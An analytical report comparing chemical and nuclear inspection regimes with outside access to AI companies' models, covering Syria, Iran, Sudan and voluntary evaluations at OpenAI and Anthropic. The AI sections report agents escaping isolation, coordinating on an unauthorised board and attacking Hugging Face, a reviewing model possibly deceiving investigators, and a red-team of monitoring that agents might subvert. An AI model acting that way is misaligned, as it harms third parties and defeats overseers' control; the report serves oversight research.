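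To reassure companies, American law also bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying OPCW inspectors, which makes a visit less likely to lead to unrelated penalties. Inspectors may not examine pricing, personnel or research data unless the Convention requires it. The US Code's *Procedures for complementary access* contains a similar list for IAEA visits. If a law on AI inspections copied this list, the exclusion of research data could keep inspectors from seeing much of what they needed.

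### Devices that answer only yes or no

Even a partial view of a nuclear warhead may show inspectors too much, because detailed measurements of its radiation can reveal its design. Researchers have therefore developed "information barriers", which measure an object but show inspectors only whether it passes an agreed test. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that privacy-preserving methods could similarly ease fears about inspecting AI chips, though they need further development.

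Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead that a state has promised to dismantle. A detector records the container's radiation, and a simple computer checks whether the radiation indicates plutonium of a type and quantity typical of weapons. The device shows a green or red light and erases the measurements. However, a lump of plutonium that was never part of a warhead might also pass this test. The device could instead compare the object with a reference warhead, but the inspectors would need to be sure that the reference was genuine.

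Both sides also have to trust the device. The host worries that it might secretly store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a green light whatever is in the container. Each side therefore has good reason to distrust a device that the other built alone. The inspectors cannot take the device home afterwards to examine it, because it might still contain secret data.

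Britain and Norway tried to reduce this problem by developing a prototype together after 2007. Another approach is to make several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged only one device out of ten, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it. If it has rigged all ten, they will take apart a rigged one, but they may not notice, because a chip with a hidden function can look the same as one without.

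## How the rights have been used, avoided and refused

States have tried out managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly in exercises, because no party has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that there had been none since the Convention entered into force in 1997. Nobody had requested an "investigation of alleged use" either, which is a separate procedure for reports of chemical attacks.

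The total was almost certainly still zero at the start of December 2026. The most likely target was Sudan. In September the OPCW said it was ready to do more there "should it be formally requested", according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026). On 23 November its Director-General mentioned only requests for clarification, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

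Over the past decade, OPCW inspectors have carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Outside Syria, the host governments generally wanted them there. Britain, for example, asked the OPCW to help identify the nerve agent used in Salisbury. Such a visit can identify a poison, but it does not give inspectors access to the country that made it.

Some preparations for challenge inspections are also incomplete. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, although the Convention requires them to. Parties must also say which radio frequencies inspectors may use, and there was no record that 107 of them had done so. These gaps could cause hours of delay in a procedure that allows as little as 12 hours' notice.

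### Sudan

The United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The United States has since imposed two rounds of sanctions (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). Sudan denies the accusation, and its own committee reported in July 2026 that it had found no evidence in the places it examined.

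In September 2026 the Washington Post described documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites for making and testing them. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that the experts the newspaper consulted found the material credible but said confirming it would require access to sites and witnesses. The documents came from Middle Eastern security officials, so an independent check would be especially useful.

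In October 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) urged all parties to support a challenge inspection of Sudan. Governments have so far preferred to make requests. Several have formally asked Sudan for an explanation, and the United States' *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use (Sudan)* (2026) asks it to declare any production facilities and munitions. In July the American ambassador told the Executive Council that Sudan should give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access". The United States could have demanded that access under Article IX without Sudan's agreement, but it did not.

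### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Security Council each set out how Syria was to disarm. Security Council Resolution 2118 required Syria to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site. The Executive Council told inspectors to visit any site that a party identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted. On paper, governments could now get inspectors into Syrian sites more easily than through a challenge inspection, with no vote to stop the visit and no five-day wait.

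Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities. But inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. They have reported 26 outstanding issues since 2014 and had resolved only seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agent and munitions that Syria might not have declared, or that inspectors could not verify.

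Reports of new attacks led the OPCW to create a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014. It could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had done so. From 2015 a joint OPCW-UN team named those responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the Convention's members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own attribution team, the Investigation and Identification Team.

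In April 2020 the new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two of which used sarin. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, Syria must therefore either have kept some sarin or have made more after its declared stockpile was gone. The investigators had thus shown that Syria's declaration was unreliable, although they had found no hidden store.

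### Douma

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto the balcony of a residential building in Douma, one of the last rebel-held areas near Damascus. About 43 people died and more than 500 were injured, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). The note, written by a law student, considers whether to respond with a challenge inspection, a procedure that has never been used.

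The Fact-Finding Mission first reached a site in Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack. By then Syrian forces and their Russian allies controlled the town, and the United States, Britain and France had already bombed targets in Syria in response. In 2019 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. In 2023 the attribution team blamed the Syrian air force.

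A challenge inspection might have been faster. If Syria had met every deadline, inspectors would have been inside the site about five days after Syria learned its location. But the delay in Douma was partly due to security problems, including shots fired at a UN team that had gone ahead to check the route. A challenge inspection would have faced the same dangers, but it would have made stalling riskier for Syria, because each missed deadline would have been a breach that inspectors had to report to every party. Under the existing arrangements, Syria could blame the delays on security while claiming to cooperate.

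The Barzah research centre in Damascus, which the three governments bombed, was also worth inspecting. The OPCW already inspected it regularly, and on the most recent visit, in November 2017, inspectors had seen nothing that conflicted with the Convention. The United States nevertheless described the centre as an important part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Either US intelligence was wrong or inspectors had missed what was happening there.

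### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reports that Syria's new leaders received its Director-General in Damascus in February 2025, along with a member of its attribution team, which had never before been allowed into the country. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 places and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agent. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that month, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. By September Syria had destroyed at least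 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

Even a willing government cannot always preserve the evidence. Before visiting a military base near Aleppo in January 2026, the OPCW advised Syria to leave some undeclared items where they were (OPCW, 2026). Seventy-five cylinders disappeared anyway, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Fighting in the region then forced the inspectors to leave the country for several weeks.

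Inspectors had a right of access to any Syrian site from 2013, but they made their largest discoveries only after the government changed, because they then had officials, former weapons scientists and documents to show them where to look. But the earlier work had kept the Syrian file open when Russia and others wanted to close it, and it gave inspectors a list of questions to put to the new authorities.

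### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Syria's allies could not have blocked a challenge inspection, because stopping one takes 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes. When the Council condemned the Ltamenah attacks in July 2020, only three members voted against and nine abstained. This weakens the common explanation that Syria never faced a challenge inspection because a powerful ally protected it. Russia could, however, have made a request seem pointless, since it could veto any Security Council action afterwards. If the expected veto were the main obstacle, governments would be more willing to challenge a state that has no ally among the Security Council's permanent members.

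Another possible reason for not requesting an inspection is fear that inspectors would find nothing and the suspected state would claim they had cleared it. Inspectors have 84 hours, the host can legitimately cover items, and munitions can leave before anyone records the traffic. Barzah shows that this worry is realistic. It should matter less where evidence is hard to remove, such as at a large production plant. A government that had strong evidence of such a plant and still did not request an inspection would probably have some other reason.

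Fear of retaliation is harder to test as an explanation. A government that demands an inspection may face one at its own military laboratories, and the United States and Russia have many secrets to protect there. If this fear deters requests, countries with few secrets should be more willing to make them. None has, but these countries also tend to have less intelligence about other states, so the lack of requests proves little.

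The explanation that states had easier alternatives fits Syria best. The 2013 decisions already gave inspectors access, and the special teams could work without any government taking responsibility for an accusation. States can also use the earlier steps in Article IX. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain jointly requested clarification from Russia on 5 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, and France wrote again in May. Exchanging letters is easy, but it does not give inspectors access to a site.

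Sudan's case could help distinguish between these explanations. No Security Council resolution gives inspectors access there, and Sudan's answers have not satisfied its main accuser. If the clarification process fails and still no state requests an inspection, the availability of easier alternatives will be a less convincing explanation. But states might also hold back because inspectors would be in danger in a civil war, or because they prefer a private deal. Some of The National's sources suggested that Washington might press Sudan to admit to the programme and destroy the weapons.

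Defenders of challenge inspection argue that the right can deter even if no one uses it. A government may decide against building a secret plant because inspectors could arrive at any time, and then there is nothing to inspect. This is plausible, but the absence of requests is equally consistent with a right that nobody takes seriously. Syria kept and used chemical weapons while the right applied to it, which is evidence against strong deterrence, although other states may have been deterred.

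Documents could reveal more than the number of requests for challenge inspections. The new Syrian authorities have handed over 37 boxes of papers, and inspectors found thousands more pages in May 2026. These might show whether Assad's officials expected a challenge inspection and hid things because of it. Internal American, British and French records from April 2018 would show whether anyone seriously considered requesting one, and why they decided against it.

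### Complementary access in practice

The IAEA, by contrast, regularly uses its right of complementary access. In recent years it has done so somewhat more than a hundred times a year, out of roughly 3,000 verification visits of all kinds. That averages about one complementary access visit a year for each state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, although states with large nuclear industries receive more.

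Most of these visits attract no attention. Together with the wider declarations, they help the IAEA reach its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use. It now reaches that conclusion for more than 70 states. For other states with comprehensive agreements, it concludes only that the declared material has remained in peaceful use.

South Korea's case suggests that the right can prompt a state to disclose past work before inspectors arrive. In August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol entered into force, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. The protocol required it to declare more about its research and allowed inspectors to take samples at the laboratory, so the government probably expected them to find out. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South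 Korea in non-compliance.

The visits have been much more contentious when the site was undeclared and the government had something to hide. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in Iran where it suspected nuclear work had taken place before 2004. Iran refused for about seven months, arguing that the agency was relying on material from hostile intelligence services. It let inspectors in that August and September, after the IAEA's Board called on it to comply. The inspectors found man-made uranium particles at both sites.

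The Additional Protocol's 24-hour notice period had no practical effect once Iran disputed the grounds for the IAEA's request. Inspectors still found evidence because particles had survived for more than 15 years.

### Dair Alzour and Parchin

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States later said it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained man-made uranium particles. Syria said these came from Israeli missiles, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria refused further visits to Dair Alzour and to three other places that might have been connected with it.

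Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, so a special inspection was the obvious way to demand access. The United States publicly raised the possibility, but neither Mohamed ElBaradei nor his successor as Director General, Yukiya Amano, requested one. They may have expected Syria to refuse, as North Korea had in 1993, and the Board to split over what to do next. Evidence at the site was also disappearing, so a late inspection could have found little, which would have helped Syria.

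Under Amano, the agency instead relied on satellite images, the samples and information from other governments. In May 2011 it reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. The agency therefore did not need a special inspection to reach a finding, although a visit might have made it more certain and won over some of the states that abstained.

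In June 2025 Syria's new government also agreed to let IAEA inspectors visit the suspected sites. As with the chemical weapons, the agency had waited more than a decade for this access. That September it reported finding uranium particles in samples it had taken in 2024, before Assad fell, at one of the three other places.

The IAEA also chose not to request a special inspection at Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected tests of explosives for nuclear weapons. It asked to visit a particular building there in early 2012. Iran refused, and satellite images then showed workers demolishing structures and removing soil. When Iran allowed sampling in September 2015, Iranian staff took the samples while the agency watched on camera. The samples contained two particles that might have been man-made uranium, too few to be conclusive. No Director General has requested a special inspection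 since the request to North Korea.

### Iran and the Additional Protocol

Iran has applied the Additional Protocol twice without ever ratifying it:

- From December 2003 to February 2006 it did so voluntarily, after the discovery of secret enrichment work. It stopped when the IAEA's Board decided to report it to the Security Council.
- From January 2016 to February 2021 it did so as part of its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law ending the wider access.

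Iran could stop applying the protocol both times because it had promised to apply it only temporarily. A ratified protocol would have been harder to abandon, though Iran's conduct under its safeguards agreement shows that ratification doesn't guarantee compliance.

Between February 2021 and June 2025, inspectors could still visit Iran's declared nuclear facilities but had no right to complementary access. The IAEA gradually lost track of things such as how many centrifuge parts Iran was making, so nobody could rule out that Iran was assembling centrifuges at a secret site.

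On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimates that when the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for several weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to verify the location of this uranium since then.

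War broke out again in February 2026. In June, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and the IAEA said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The two sides soon disagreed about its terms. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Grossi said the deal required access, while Tehran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final agreement.

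IAEA inspectors now have very little access in Iran. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, they visited only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). In early December, the head of Iran's nuclear programme said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that its Leader had not authorised talks, according to *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

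Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). His argument does not explain why Iran ended complementary access in 2021 or kept inspectors waiting in 2020. But the attacks have probably made it easier for Iranian officials to defend refusing inspections at home, because they can say that cooperation did not protect the sites and may have helped the attackers choose their targets.

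### What happens after refusal

The IAEA's Board can find a state in non-compliance, cut off the agency's technical help and report it to the Security Council. The Board can only recommend suspending the state's membership rights. Suspension itself takes a two-thirds majority in the General Conference of all IAEA members. The OPCW's members have similar powers, but neither organisation can force a state to admit inspectors. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

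| Case | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | The IAEA's Board found a breach and reported it to the Security Council | A deal with the United States froze the plants at Yongbyon, but inspectors did not get into the suspected waste stores |
| Iran, 2005–06 | The Board found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol; UN sanctions began in December 2006, and wider access returned in 2016 |
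| Syria's nuclear programme, 2011 | The Board found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council | The Security Council took no action |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2021 | The OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office | Assad's government did not change course; a new one regained these rights in 2026 |
| Iran, 2025 | The Board found non-compliance | Israel attacked the next day, and Iran later closed the bombed sites to inspectors |

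Suspending Syria's voting rights worked badly against Assad. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this and lost its vote in April 2021. A government willing to use nerve agents was unlikely to give them up for the sake of a vote at the OPCW. al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) argues that the Convention has no real enforcement mechanism because its drafters assumed that states willing to join would also comply.

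The members later relaxed the terms for ending the suspension. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure first, but in November 2025 the members let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". Syria had not completed any of the measures by late May 2026, yet it regained its rights in July. This was a sensible way to treat a new government that was helping inspectors to expose the old one. Syria also needs the other members' support because it has neither the money nor the technical means to destroy what inspectors find, according to the OPCW (2025).

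Iran's experience with the Security Council is the best evidence that penalties can restore access. UN sanctions, together with heavier American and European ones, damaged its economy, and the 2015 deal gave Iran relief from them in exchange for tighter limits and wider inspections. Sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but they did not secure access by themselves. The deal took almost ten years to reach, and it also let Iran keep its enrichment programme.

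The 2015 deal also tried to get around the Security Council veto. Any of the remaining parties could complain to the Council that Iran was in serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the sanctions relief, but not to preserve it. Like the vote on challenge inspections, the rule favoured the accuser if no decision was reached. It is the nearest precedent for the automatic triggers in some proposed AI treaties.

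Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called the move invalid and said they would not apply the sanctions. Iran had agreed with the IAEA earlier in September on steps towards resuming inspections, but it declared that agreement void after the sanctions returned. As the designers of the snapback intended, no veto could stop it, but inspectors were now further from gaining access to the bombed sites than they had been a few weeks before.

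## Access to AI systems that companies grant by choice

In most cases, outside examiners need the company's consent each time they examine one of its AI models, just as inspectors need a state's consent for each visit when it has no inspection treaty. The company also decides how much the examiner can see. Some examiners only send a model questions, while others have a desk and a laptop in the company's offices.

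### How deep access can go

| Access | What the examiner does | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Sends it questions and tasks, and reads the replies | What can this version do, and how does it behave in a test? |
| Reasoning and internal state | Reads the notes that many models write before they answer, or measures activity inside the model as it runs | Why did the model act as it did, and did it recognise the test? |
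| Weights | Runs, retrains or takes apart a copy without the company's help | What could the model do if someone removed its safeguards? |
| Internal documents and logs | Reads reports, code and records of what models have done | What has happened inside the company, and do its safeguards cover it? |
| Interviews | Questions engineers and researchers | What do the records mean, and what is missing from them? |

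An examiner who has a model's weights can study the model for months without learning how the company uses it. Handing over the weights is also the riskiest form of access for the developer, because a copy could leak.

Until recently, outside testers often queried only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and some of the worst risks may arise then. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this because it hopes to become such an evaluator, but its argument is sound.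 Like an inspector at a declared reactor, a tester who queries one model learns nothing about models the company has not mentioned.

In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, described what a proper investigation of a serious incident would need. According to The Decoder, investigators would have to run the models involved, read full transcripts and interview staff, among other things, and the work might take weeks or months.

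### Government testers

Britain and the United States both have government bodies that test models with the developers' agreement. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 the American body signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company.

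Government testers can draw on classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that a charity doesn't have. But these agreements are voluntary, and the institutes examine what the developer submits. The agreements don't give them a right to search for a model that the developer has not shared.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leading American AI companies signed what Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia attended the meeting. The accord's standards are voluntary, though President Trump compared it to a constitution. He also said he was considering a ten-person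 board to police AI safety.

The reported wording has auditors judge a system against its designers' intentions, so a harmful system that worked as intended could pass the audit. Auditors also need definite claims to check. Four days before the signing, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have a declared quantity of material to check.

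Anthropic soon acted on the pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations. It argues that outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions, because it cannot publish safety information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It also says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. However, the company still chooses the evaluators.

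### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and the terms on which they worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

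OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, since many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, but the answer could also shift some of the blame onto the test's designers. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned remedies. They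 were also not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, which brought the total to six days. Fortune (2026) describes criticism of the short visit and the narrow scope.

OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied the roughly 285 transcripts it selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, the company ran a broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether agents were still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted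 for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

This resembles the completeness problem in nuclear safeguards. The investigators could check one set of records against a second, but both came from OpenAI. The method could also only find agents that had used this message board during the agreed dates.

OpenAI did not let the investigators query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. It had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore only read records of what the model had done, and could not run it under different conditions to see what else it might do. The restriction is understandable, since the model had just taken part in a break-in. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset.

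The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not read the agents' long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. The investigators warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

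Before publication, OpenAI could redact any information not already public. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report to the company had over a hundred. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The company also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes.

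The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. That concern influenced their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. An inspector with a right to return would have less reason for such concern.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI's monitoring system

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a second examination, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They worked from 21 July to 11 August.

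The two examiners could read OpenAI's code, its internal documentation and the monitoring system's instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They focused on how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. This access was much deeper than querying a model, and the examiners could not have answered their questions from the model alone.

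They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. METR published a post about the exercise on 22 October, ten weeks after it ended. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR describes the exercise as a pilot of "deep access", not an attempt at full public transparency. Some secrecy is justified here, since publishing weaknesses before the company fixes them could help someone exploit them.

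The examiners assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings do not establish how well the expanded system works. OpenAI has told METR that it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. METR would need OpenAI's permission again to do so.

### Control over what the public learns

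The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Under the October arrangement, the company cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, followed in November.

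| Examination | What the examiners saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October | The company's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
| METR's assessment, November | Extensive internal data | Redact information that was not public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

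Anthropic redacted nothing when it had more power to do so, probably because the reviewers had seen only a report that Anthropic had written itself. In November, the reviewers had seen far more material that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, but readers cannot judge the missing evidence themselves.

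An inspection can still be useful under this kind of secrecy. The IAEA also keeps much of what states tell it confidential and reports its conclusions. But unlike METR, the IAEA has a treaty right of access and answers to a board of governments.

### The six questions applied

| Question | Hugging Face investigation | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand access? | Nobody; OpenAI agreed to give it | Nobody; Anthropic agreed to give it |
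| On what ground? | A particular incident | General assessment of risk, with no incident needed |
| To what? | Selected records and staff, but not the main model | Internal information and tools, with access similar to an employee's |
| How soon? | 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended | Continuing access, which began in October 2026 |
| What may be withheld? | Anything OpenAI chose not to supply, and any non-public information in the published text | Certain sensitive information in the published text |
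| What follows refusal? | No set penalty | No set penalty, though refusing all outside evaluators would break the voluntary accord |

The Anthropic arrangement is stronger on most of these questions. In particular, evaluators already on site can notice a problem that nobody has reported. But neither arrangement gives the examiner a right to demand access.

### Invitations as a substitute for rights

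Companies have let outsiders publish findings that embarrassed them. OpenAI invited an investigation from which the public learned that hundreds of the company's agents had worked together on the attack. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

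Companies may also be more candid when access is voluntary. OpenAI's researchers explained their data during a busy period, and the company supplied more than it had first offered. Staff answering a legal demand, such as the EU's requests for information about the same incidents, might be more guarded and let lawyers respond for them.

Under the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme, states can supply trade data and other information beyond what their agreements require. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers a similar scheme for AI companies moderately feasible, partly because companies might volunteer information to avoid stricter laws. But Krawec notes that it would depend on the companies' continued consent. The nuclear scheme adds to binding agreements, so a state that stops volunteering information still has to submit its basic declarations.

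When a company grants access by invitation, it chooses the examiner, the subject and the end date. OpenAI could keep the later compromise of its own systems out of the Hugging Face investigation, without falsifying anything, by setting the end date at 13 July. It had a reason to choose that date, because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. An inspectorate with its own right of access could have accepted that reason and still asked about the following week.

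When access depends on invitations, outsiders also learn more about some companies than others. The company-specific reviews and tests that METR lists for 2026 all concern Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer with more to hide can decline to invite anyone. Similarly, South Africa's openness to the IAEA after 1991 was useful but gave inspectors no access to sites in North Korea.

METR depends on the companies it examines for access but not for fees. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. So far, METR has kept its access to Anthropic despite criticizing the company. It reported vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and received much deeper access in October.

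That is encouraging, but Anthropic was also under pressure that autumn. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times. A better test would be whether a company continues to grant access after a damaging report when the public is paying less attention.

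## Access to AI systems that the law can compel

OpenAI could deny METR's investigators access to the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face because no law required it to let them use the model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, might now be able to compel such access. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand access to certain AI models and to fine companies that refuse. Other governments can demand documents from AI companies, and South Korea's can send officials to their offices.

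These are all powers over companies, held by a government or, in the EU's case, by a body that 27 governments set up. None lets an international inspectorate examine what a state does.

The EU's powers come from its 2024 AI Act. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These models can do a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers they pose, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers.

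### From questions to a demand for access

The Commission can put pressure on a company in stages:

1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documents that the Act requires the company to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
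3. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, and the Commission may request access to it for that purpose. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its approval.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission may require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
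5. Under Article 101, it may fine the company.

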